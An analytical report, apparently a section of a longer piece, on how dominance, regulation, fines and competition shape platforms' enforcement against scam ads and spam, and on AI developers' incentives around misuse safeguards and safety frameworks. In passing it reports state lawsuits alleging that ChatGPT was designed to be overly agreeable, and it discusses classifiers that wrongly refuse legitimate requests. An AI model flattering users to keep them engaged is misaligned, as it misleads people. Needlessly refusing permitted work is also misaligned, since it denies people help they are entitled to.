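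The European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Google at first defended its spam policy. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, to try to settle the case, Google then stopped applying manual spam demotions (those imposed by its staff) for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein from 30 August 2026. The policy hasn't changed elsewhere, according to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026).

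Google was responding to a real problem. Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines were the most common kind of site to enter Google's top results for the first time, and concluded that adding a low-quality review section to a respected publication was lucrative. But the publishers had good reason to fear a mistake. When one search engine handles nine out of ten searches, a page it wrongly demotes loses most of its search visitors, and the owner can't replace them elsewhere. The same mistake by a small search engine does far less damage.

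Dominance therefore weakened enforcement here by giving Google's decisions so much power over other businesses that a regulator stepped in, not by making Google careless. Google also competes for advertising with the publishers it was demoting, so the Commission had grounds to ask whether the spam rule served users or Google.

The settlement offer could let researchers measure how much the manual demotions had been reducing spam. They could run the same searches from inside and outside the affected countries and count the spam in each set of results. However, reports of altered results for automated searches begin only weeks after the change, which could complicate the comparison.

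### Does dominance cause weak enforcement?

Google's advertising business is strong evidence that dominant companies don't always neglect enforcement. Mehta found that Google had monopoly power over the text ads that appear beside search results, though not over search advertising as a whole. Yet Google has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, despite the cost. Meta's staff concluded in an internal review, seen by Reuters, that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. A verified advertiser can still run a scam, and Meta's staff were judging a rival from outside, though they had no obvious reason to flatter Google.

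Platforms that don't dominate their market can also enforce weakly. X cut four-fifths of its safety engineers while competing with much larger social networks, and Bing let through more review spam than Google despite having a small fraction of Google's users.

Dominance changes how much a company loses by letting abuse through. In the rule that a ban pays only when p > R/L, part of L is the business a company loses when users leave. In the earlier example, an account brings in $95 and costs the company $100 if it is abusive, so the threshold is 95%. Suppose $60 of that cost is expected fines and $40 is lost business. If users have nowhere else to go, the lost business might shrink to $10. L is then $70, less than the $95 the account brings in, so the company profits from keeping an advertiser it knows is a fraudster. But dominance also attracts regulators. If they raise the expected fines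 to $160, L becomes $170 and the threshold drops to 56%.

Dominance probably allows weak enforcement more than it causes it. Google's 2020 experiment is good evidence that dominance gives it this freedom, because it found that Google would lose only a modest amount by lowering quality. There is no comparable evidence that Google has used this freedom to tolerate more abuse. The disappearing warnings are the closest evidence, but they were rare, inconsistent and not tied to any rule.

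A proper test would measure how one company's enforcement varies with the competition it faces. Google's market share differs between countries, so researchers could compare the prevalence of spam where it has strong rivals and where it has none. They would have to allow for differences in language and in how hard spammers try. If Google uses much the same filters everywhere, a strong rival in one country would improve results in every country, so the comparison would miss the effect of competition.

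## What has made platforms enforce more strictly?

When enforcement gets stricter, the circumstances help show what had been holding it back. If a company could already catch more abuse but did so only under threat of fines, lack of technology was probably not the main obstacle.

### Taiwan makes scam ads expensive

Taiwan is the best-documented case. Internal Meta documents describe it, largely from the company's side. Reuters based stories on these documents, and the Pulitzer Prizes republished those stories.

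In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products before running their ads. Regulators also told Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but in the following months it did too little to satisfy the regulators.

In 2024 Taiwan's regulators demanded that Meta verify all advertisers, and said they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. Meta's staff calculated that if the company disobeyed, the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than paying them. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

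The threat worked because the fine was so large compared with what one ad earns. Meta estimated that 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth about $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. Fines for 1,900 ads would have equaled that revenue. Under the R/L rule, a fine this large raises L so much that even a small chance of fraud justifies blocking the ad.

Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, which is less than 0.2% of the $342 million. The total was small partly because Meta can avoid a fine by removing an ad within 24 hours of an official notice. In May the digital minister, Huang Yen-nun, told legislators that he was fining Meta over only two ads from one batch because Facebook had removed the rest in time, according to the Taipei Times (2025). That summer the Taipei city government reported more ads that had stayed up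 past the deadline. After meeting prosecutors, police and Meta, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs concluded that the failures were systemic and fined the company NT$2.5 million, just over $80,000.

The change affected where ads could run. When the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought test ads in November 2025, Meta's system let him show them in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, but not in Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification.

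Police still detected many of the scams, though. Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau complained in 2025 that Meta removed scam posts only after officers reported them, and called this an "endless loop", according to Taiwan News. Facebook took down more than 38,000 scam ads in the first quarter of that year.

Platforms faced no comparable threat in Hong Kong. Financial regulators there considered stricter measures against scams, but instead drafted a voluntary "anti-scam charter" with help from Meta's staff. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues in July 2025 that the final text "does not introduce new commitments". The regulators told Reuters that they had no power to impose advertiser verification themselves. Google also signed the charter and said it did so voluntarily to benefit its customers.

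### Why one figure is 96% and another 29%

Taiwan's digital ministry credits stricter regulation with cutting scam ads about investments by 96% and ads that impersonate people by 94%. Meta's own tests found that verification cut scam ads by 29% at most. The two sets of figures measure different things:

| | Taiwan's digital ministry | Meta's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of ad | Investment scams; impersonation | Scam ads in general |
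| Measures included | All of Taiwan's stricter regulation | Verification alone |
| Period | About a year | Immediately after verification began |
| Place | Taiwan | Taiwan and Singapore |

Besides requiring verification, Taiwan built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms and opened a portal where citizens can report fraud. Both help officials find ads that Meta must then remove within 24 hours. Investment scams had prompted the original law, so they probably got the most attention. If a scammer switched from fake investments to fake shops, the ministry's figure would improve even though the fraud continued.

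Verification alone is unlikely to have achieved a 96% cut. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that compares totals, verified advertisers produced a third of the problematic ads, and blocking all unverified advertisers would remove at most two-thirds. Some scammers will also pass the check with borrowed or forged documents.

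The ministry's counting method, which it didn't explain to Reuters, may also have made the 96% too high. Officials who search for scam ads can find fewer of them without a matching fall in the number users see, as happened in Japan after Meta cleaned up the results of such searches. Meta's 29% is the better estimate of the effect of verification alone, although Meta had a financial reason to hope for a low number.

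Scammers still target Taiwan. Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026), or about 380,000 a month. That count doesn't measure how many got through.

### The blocked ads went elsewhere

Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and Meta's software divides their budget among those countries. Suppose a scammer spends $1,000 a day on ads, $400 of it in Taiwan and $600 in Malaysia. If Taiwan's rule blocks the ads there, the software can move the $400 to Malaysia. Taiwan's scam-ad figures then improve, Malaysians see more scams, and Meta earns the same amount.

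Meta found this pattern in its experiments. According to a March 2025 document, revenue from the ads blocked in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move too. Meta recouped much of the lost revenue this way, but the exact amount isn't in the documents.

Taiwan's improvement therefore overstates the worldwide benefit. Taiwan's rule also cost Meta less than it would if every country adopted it, because scammers blocked everywhere would have nowhere left to spend their money. Staff prepared notes for Mark Zuckerberg warning that countries that received the displaced scams would probably crack down too. Meta couldn't determine whether he had received the notes.

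Singapore may be an example of how pressure on platforms builds. Its police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. After Reuters asked about Meta's documents in late 2025, the government demanded a formal explanation from the company and said it would broaden its verification rules, partly by requiring facial recognition against impersonators of public figures.

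### What it would cost to verify everyone

Meta could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks, according to the documents. Staff estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta would also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue because it would have to block some advertisers. 4.8% of Meta's 2024 revenue is $7.9 billion.

A 4.8% loss is a lot of money, but it suggests that most unverified advertisers would pass verification. Advertisers that Meta had already verified brought in 55% of its ad revenue in 2024, so the loss would be only about a tenth of what the others paid. Managers also worried that verifying everyone would reduce sales of a subscription that includes a verification badge and costs businesses up to $349.99 a month.

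In Meta's tests, verifying advertisers quickly removed up to 29% of scam ads. That reduction is valuable, though it also supports the claim by Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, that verification is "not a silver bullet". Stone argued that it works best alongside "higher-impact tools". In November 2024, Meta's own staff described such checks as "commonly understood to be effective" and proposed a public goal of verifying all advertisers, partly to gain a stronger position with lawmakers. Meta planned to announce the goal in the first half of 2025, but postponed it and then cancelled it.

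In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a weaker version, aiming to get 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a "local ice cream shop". When The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked why the goal wasn't 100%, Meta said verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

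The remaining 10% of revenue could include a great deal of fraud. Meta's ad revenue was $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's ad revenue gains 26% on the day a New Mexico judge*). At that rate, 10% is about $25 billion a year, more than three times what Meta's staff thought it earned from high-risk scam ads in 2024. The plan also depends on Meta correctly judging which advertisers are low-risk. In November a Meta policy director, Sezen Yeşil, said that half of its advertisers were verified (Haberler, 2026, *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor*). We can't tell from this how close Meta is to its target, which is a share of revenue, because a small number of large advertisers can account for most of the money.

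The announcement came about four months after Reuters' first story, so bad publicity may have contributed. Publicity had led Facebook to tighten its rules before. After Russians posing as Americans bought political ads in 2016, Facebook began requiring identity documents from political advertisers in the United States in 2018. Rob Leathern, who ran that effort, expected the company to extend verification. But publicity can't explain all of the recent change, since the verified share had risen from 55% to 70% before the announcement.

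Meta may also be expanding verification to stall regulation. Its internal "playbook" for delaying mandatory verification was to offer a voluntary scheme first and later impose it on "new and risky" advertisers, and the 2026 plan looks similar. Stone denied that Meta tries to stall regulation. Whatever its motive, Meta will have checked many more advertisers if it meets its target.

### Advertisers left X, but the safety staff didn't come back

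Elon Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November, IBM, Apple, Disney and others suspended their ads after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and a watchdog group found ads beside pro-Nazi content. Musk publicly told the advertisers, in obscene terms, that he didn't want them back. In 2024 X sued an advertising industry alliance, accusing it of organising an illegal boycott, and the alliance shut down within days.

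In January 2024 X announced that it would hire 100 moderators in Texas, enough to replace about one in twelve of the trust and safety workers it had lost by May 2023. The announcement came shortly before X's chief executive testified to the US Senate about child sexual exploitation, so pressure from Congress is a more likely cause than pressure from advertisers.

Yet Citron mostly credits advertisers for the growth of safety teams a decade earlier. One difference is that Musk controlled X and could accept the losses. The boycott also left X with less money to pay moderators. X could also offer advertisers tools that kept their ads away from posts with chosen keywords, which protects a brand without removing the posts.

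Advertisers have influenced which scams Meta pursues. In 2022 it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. But according to a planning document for early 2023, Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Stone said Meta had since substantially expanded its staff working on scam ads.

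### Fines in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The companies that run them must assess their services' risks every year, reduce those risks and submit to independent audits. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services under these rules.

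X received the first fine, €120 million, in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. It could comply without removing any more abuse, though greater transparency would help outsiders measure enforcement. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). Musk is still trying to overturn the fine, with the US government's support, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

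Two fines on online shops were larger. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 and approved Temu's plan for stronger action in October (Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026)). In July it fined AliExpress a record €550 million for failing to curb sales of unsafe and counterfeit goods (ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026)). Temu's plan doesn't yet show that enforcement has changed. The Commission could test that by buying random samples of products now and in a year.

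Meta settled an EU case on 30 November 2026 without a fine. Users in the EU will be able to report illegal content in two clicks, down from the 11 to 20 counted by the European Commission, and to attach evidence when they appeal a removal. Meta has four months to make these changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). Easier reporting will reduce abuse only if Meta acts on the reports, and its own staff estimated that it dismissed nearly all valid reports about scam messages in 2023.

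Three days later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from millions of scam ads, which together appeared billions of times in the EU. Meta's first four annual risk assessments had identified the risk, yet it remained largely unchanged. If the Commission is right, Meta documented the risk for years without a matching improvement in enforcement. Meta can still contest the findings. In the earlier case about reporting tools, it denied breaking the law.

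The Commission suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. The largest possible fine, 6% of turnover, would be $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. By coincidence, Meta's staff expected universal verification to cost the same amount in its first year, counting the $2 billion and the lost revenue. But the revenue loss would recur every year, while the Commission's largest fine so far is €550 million. Taiwan's fines were much smaller in total but had more effect, because each additional scam ad could bring another fine.

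### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's early fines were against companies much smaller than Meta. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for information, and that December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks.

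The Act did lead larger services to check users' ages. Pornhub and Reddit began doing so for British users in July 2025, when the duty to check took effect. A regulator can easily see whether a site has an age check, but it is much harder to see what share of scam ads a platform misses.

Enforcement against fraud remains weak. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. In March 2026 the British government published a strategy to give technology, telecoms and financial companies more responsibility for stopping fraud, but critics said in The Record that it imposed few real obligations. Hong Kong's charter had much the same problem.

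### Lawsuits

The private suits over scam ads haven't yet produced a judgment on how well Meta enforces its rules, so there is little reason to credit them with any change. Cases on other subjects have involved large sums. In October 2026 Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement about teenagers, hours after a New Mexico judge set the $25 billion penalty, which carries 15% annual interest. The New Mexico penalty equals about five weeks of Meta's ad revenue for that quarter, which Rijo notes grew by 26%.

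A penalty that size could change Meta's calculations about scams if the company expected to pay a similar one over them. But several of the suits accuse Meta of misleading people about its efforts, and a company can fix that by catching more scams or, more cheaply, by promising less. If a court ordered Meta to run specific checks on advertisers, promising less would not be enough.

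## Do AI developers face the same pressures as platforms?

Meta had a financial reason to tolerate scam ads, because the scammers paid it and other people bore most of the losses. An AI developer can be in the same position. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails may be a paying customer, and the people who receive the emails may never have used the chatbot. But developers earn and spend money differently from platforms, so they don't always gain by allowing abuse.

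| | Social media platform | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Advertisers | Subscribers, businesses that pay for each use and, increasingly, advertisers |
| What an abusive customer is worth | Almost everything they pay | What they pay, minus the cost of the computing power they use |
| What safeguards cost | Reviewers, lost ad sales, mistakenly blocked ads | Computing power, slower answers, later releases, mistakenly refused requests |
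| Who bears the harm | Mostly the platform's users | Users, and people who have never used the product |
| How easily customers can leave | Users would leave their friends behind | Fairly easily, since rivals sell similar models |

### What an abusive customer is worth

Showing one more ad costs Meta almost nothing, so nearly all the money from a scam ad is profit. An AI developer, by contrast, pays for the computing power behind every answer. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $30 worth of computing power, the developer saves $10 a month by banning them, even if they have done nothing wrong. Someone who uses a subscription to write scam messages all day may well cost the developer more than they pay.

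Many businesses instead buy metered access, paying for each request their software sends to the model. If the price of a request is higher than the cost of answering it, a metered customer who automates abuse on a large scale is profitable. R in the R/L rule should therefore be the profit from a customer, not the revenue.

Suppose a company pays $5 million a year for metered access and costs the developer $3 million to serve, so R is $2 million. Its requests look like attempts to break into other companies' computers. The company says its clients hire it to test their security, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that this is a lie. If an abusive customer would cost the developer $4 million in lawsuits and lost business, a ban saves money only if the chance of a lie is above 50%, so the developer keeps the customer. For a subscriber who brings in $100 of profit and could do the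 same damage, a ban saves money at any chance above 0.0025%. Meta let its High Value Accounts collect more than 500 strikes, and an AI developer has a similar reason to tolerate more from the customers who pay it the most.

A mistaken ban can also cost more than R. A business that has built its product on one model may have to shut the product down until it finds a replacement model, and other customers who hear about the ban may split their work between several developers.

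The developer can do better by investigating than by guessing, though. Keeping the customer without checking is worth $1.2 million on average ($2 million minus 20% of $4 million). If a $50,000 investigation reliably shows whether the customer is abusive, the developer can keep the customer only if it is honest, which is worth $1.55 million on average (80% of $2 million, minus $50,000). In this example, investigating earns the developer an average of $350,000 more. But if an abusive customer cost the developer only $1.5 million, the developer would profit even from keeping one and would gain nothing from investigating.

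### What a safeguard costs

Checking every request with a model as large as the one that answers it would roughly double the computing power needed. Developers can avoid most of this increase by using a small classifier first. If the classifier uses 1% as much computing power as an answer and passes 2% of requests to the large model, checking adds about 3% to the total. Checking still takes up chips that could serve customers, and users wait longer if the check has to finish before the answer appears.

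Mistaken refusals may well harm AI developers more than mistaken enforcement harms platforms. Suppose customers send a billion requests a day, and 10,000 of them would help someone do serious harm. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly refuses only 0.1% of legitimate requests would block 9,000 harmful requests and about a million legitimate ones. Fewer than 1% of its refusals would be correct. That share would be absurdly low for a spam filter, but it might be acceptable for a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons.

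Biologists, security researchers and others whose legitimate work resembles misuse probably run into these refusals most often. They notice a mistaken refusal immediately, but nobody sees the attacks that correct refusals prevent.

### Rivalry instead of dominance

Google could make its search results worse for three months and lose less than 1% of its search revenue. An AI developer that made its model worse would probably lose more, because a business can send the same request to two models and compare the answers. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, several early testers publicly complained about it, and one declined to recommend it for coding over a rival model from Anthropic.

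That account comes from *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which also relays a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's finances. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue extended over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target. It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), and insiders said it stalled because customers hadn't increased their spending. OpenAI also reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

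OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. A source familiar with its finances said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it can afford safeguards. Neither article connects the sales shortfall with weaker enforcement. But a company missing its sales targets has more reason to worry about each customer it wrongly refuses, especially if a rival will answer the same request.

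Competition can also put pressure on a developer's assessment of how dangerous its models are. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for severe risks, and under it a test result can oblige the company to add expensive protections or delay a model. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, explaining why the company loosened it. He said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. He has an interest in defending those decisions, but he had little to gain from admitting that the pressure existed.

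Each developer might be willing to pay for strict safeguards if its rivals had to do the same. If it adopts them alone, it loses the customer, and the abuser may still get the answer elsewhere.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI now runs an advertising platform. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and in May let American advertisers of all sizes buy them without going through its staff, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. By the end of August the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is only about 2% of the company's revenue, but the business is growing fast. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 in October. The larger number is the total that have run a campaign since the launch, according to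 OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in the week the tests began and explained why in a New York Times essay that DT Next republished. She worries that advertisers could manipulate people using what they have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She doesn't object to ads in themselves, since AI is expensive to run and ads can pay for people who can't afford a subscription. OpenAI promised to label ads clearly and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

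She compares this with Facebook, which promised early on that users would control their data and vote on policy changes, but later abandoned the votes. She proposes adding a surcharge for businesses to pay for free users, giving an independent board binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations for ads, or putting users' data in a trust that must act in their interests.

OpenAI's written ad rules have already moved in the direction Hitzig feared. The February announcement said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics". In April, OpenAI stopped automatically excluding ads from conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice. In August, it began allowing ads for licensed American lawyers, according to the list of changes in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026). Ads remain banned from conversations about a user's own sensitive health conditions, grief or serious money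 problems.

These changes concern the written rule rather than its enforcement, and they don't show that OpenAI has broken its promises about labels and answers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) draws a similarly limited conclusion from a test by SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking. In July, 28.7% of the test's commercial healthcare questions produced an ad, compared with 25.9% of all its questions. The result doesn't show that OpenAI's system had failed, because shopping questions about healthcare are different from conversations about someone's own illness.

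OpenAI's stated ad policy is stricter than Meta's practice in at least one way. OpenAI says it won't run an ad that its systems can't review, while Meta kept flagged ads from its large Chinese agencies running until a person had looked at them. But OpenAI says only that its checks on new advertisers "may include" verification, and most of its reviews are automated.

OpenAI says that advertisers don't get access to private conversations and that its measures of trust have remained strong. OpenAI (2026) also reported in March that few users dismissed the ads. These figures can't show whether scams are getting through, because people who believe a scam ad have no reason to dismiss it or to trust ChatGPT less. An estimate of the prevalence of scam ads would be much more useful.

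### What a developer can see, and what it can't take back

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, every request and answer passes through its systems. It can block a dangerous answer before anyone reads it and train the model to refuse. Platforms have much less control over scams, which often continue in private messages or on other websites. An AI developer therefore has less excuse for missing obvious abuse.

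Developers can't always tell the purpose of a request by reading it, though. A burglar and a security tester may ask the same question, and an abuser can divide a project into harmless-looking parts and send them from several accounts. Business customers also want to keep their data confidential, so a developer that reads their conversations more closely could lose sales.

The worst misuse of AI is also rarer and more harmful than scam ads. A platform that misses one scam can learn from thousands of others. A developer with poor protection against biological weapons might go for years without any visible harm and then contribute to a disaster. The R/L rule works badly here, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a customer brings in $2 million of profit and has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average damage is $10 million, so society would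 be better off if the developer banned the customer. But if the developer is worth $150 billion, its own average loss is at most $1.5 million, so on average it makes money by keeping the customer. Its managers may still care about the victims for non-financial reasons.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer then can't ban accounts or check requests, and users can retrain the model to stop it refusing, so any enforcement has to happen before the release. People refused by a model on a company's servers can also switch to one they run themselves, just as scammers blocked in Taiwan could spend their budgets in other countries. The refusal still helps if the model they switch to is less capable.

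### Pressures towards caution

A business that puts an AI model into its product doesn't want the model to insult its customers or leak their data. Forlini notes that Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company, has won many business customers. They may not have chosen it for safety, since programmers also like its models. And a bank that wants a well-behaved assistant for its website may not care whether the developer's model helps a stranger write phishing emails.

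Lawsuits also make harm more expensive. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want damages, civil penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.

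The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing while it "undermines safety in the pursuit of profit", in the words of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. All the incidents in the suits may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the states doubt that the current version is safer.

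These suits mainly allege harm by ChatGPT itself, so they raise L more for that kind of harm than for fraud against strangers, who rarely know which model the fraudster used. Developers may still be easier to sue than platforms, because Section 230 may not cover answers that come from a developer's own model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants new AI laws to leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. The limit on how much a company can lose is one reason to think he is right.

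In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" but argues that AI developers can also compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's own recollection, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

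Anthropic's decisions to delay its own models are better evidence for Amodei's argument. In November 2026 he disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he described this as one of several "costly delays". Anthropic separately postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

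*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. One morning's trading can't refute that prediction, but these investors didn't punish the company for delaying. The pause will be a harder test if it lasts, because Anthropic decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough, and each week gives its rivals more time to win its customers.

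## Have AI developers' misuse rules and safeguards already weakened?

Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models in November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make them safe enough. On that occasion at least, its conduct became stricter even though its written rule had loosened.

Arguments about whether AI developers are backsliding often confuse safety frameworks, which limit what the developer may do, with usage policies, which limit what its customers may do. Dropping a promise to pause training doesn't make phishing easier, and a developer that keeps such promises may still be bad at catching fraudsters.

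### Promises to pause

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Four of those eight (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

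The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For the index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

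These grades are a poor measure of whether misuse safeguards have weakened. Only one of the six areas graded, current harms, comes close to covering misuse. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F after the previous edition, but the institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which could lower a grade even if a company hadn't changed. The institute relied mostly on public documents and couldn't verify what companies told it, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts were already very worried about advanced AI. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights.

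The finding about pauses depends much less on the experts' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. These are the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Of its recommendations for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (February 2026) |
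| OpenAI | No release of a model above "medium risk" | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (April 2025) |

The new Anthropic wording comes from version 3.0 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the stricter protections for future models are now only recommendations, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights.

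Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic (2026) also found that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to rule out a high risk, but the results don't prove one either. Anthropic added that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. These arguments are reasonable, but they also suit a company that would lose customers by pausing.

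Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's old policy was already conditional, since a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. They think the biggest change is that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. The old policy favored keeping strong safeguards in that case, while the new one favors going ahead, because it requires "strong evidence" or "clear evidence" about competitors before Anthropic has to delay anything.

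Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep, and they note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many other close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic has since moved slightly back toward its earlier policy. It writes in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment applies. This is a statement of intent, which Anthropic could satisfy by considering a pause and then continuing.

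OpenAI's change came earlier and has more conditions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises that before relaxing its requirements it will confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Because OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, outsiders should be able to tell if it ever makes one.

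Dropping the "medium risk" limit was probably a smaller change than it sounds. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a highly capable model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see an update but objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" than the old one but "totally inadequate".

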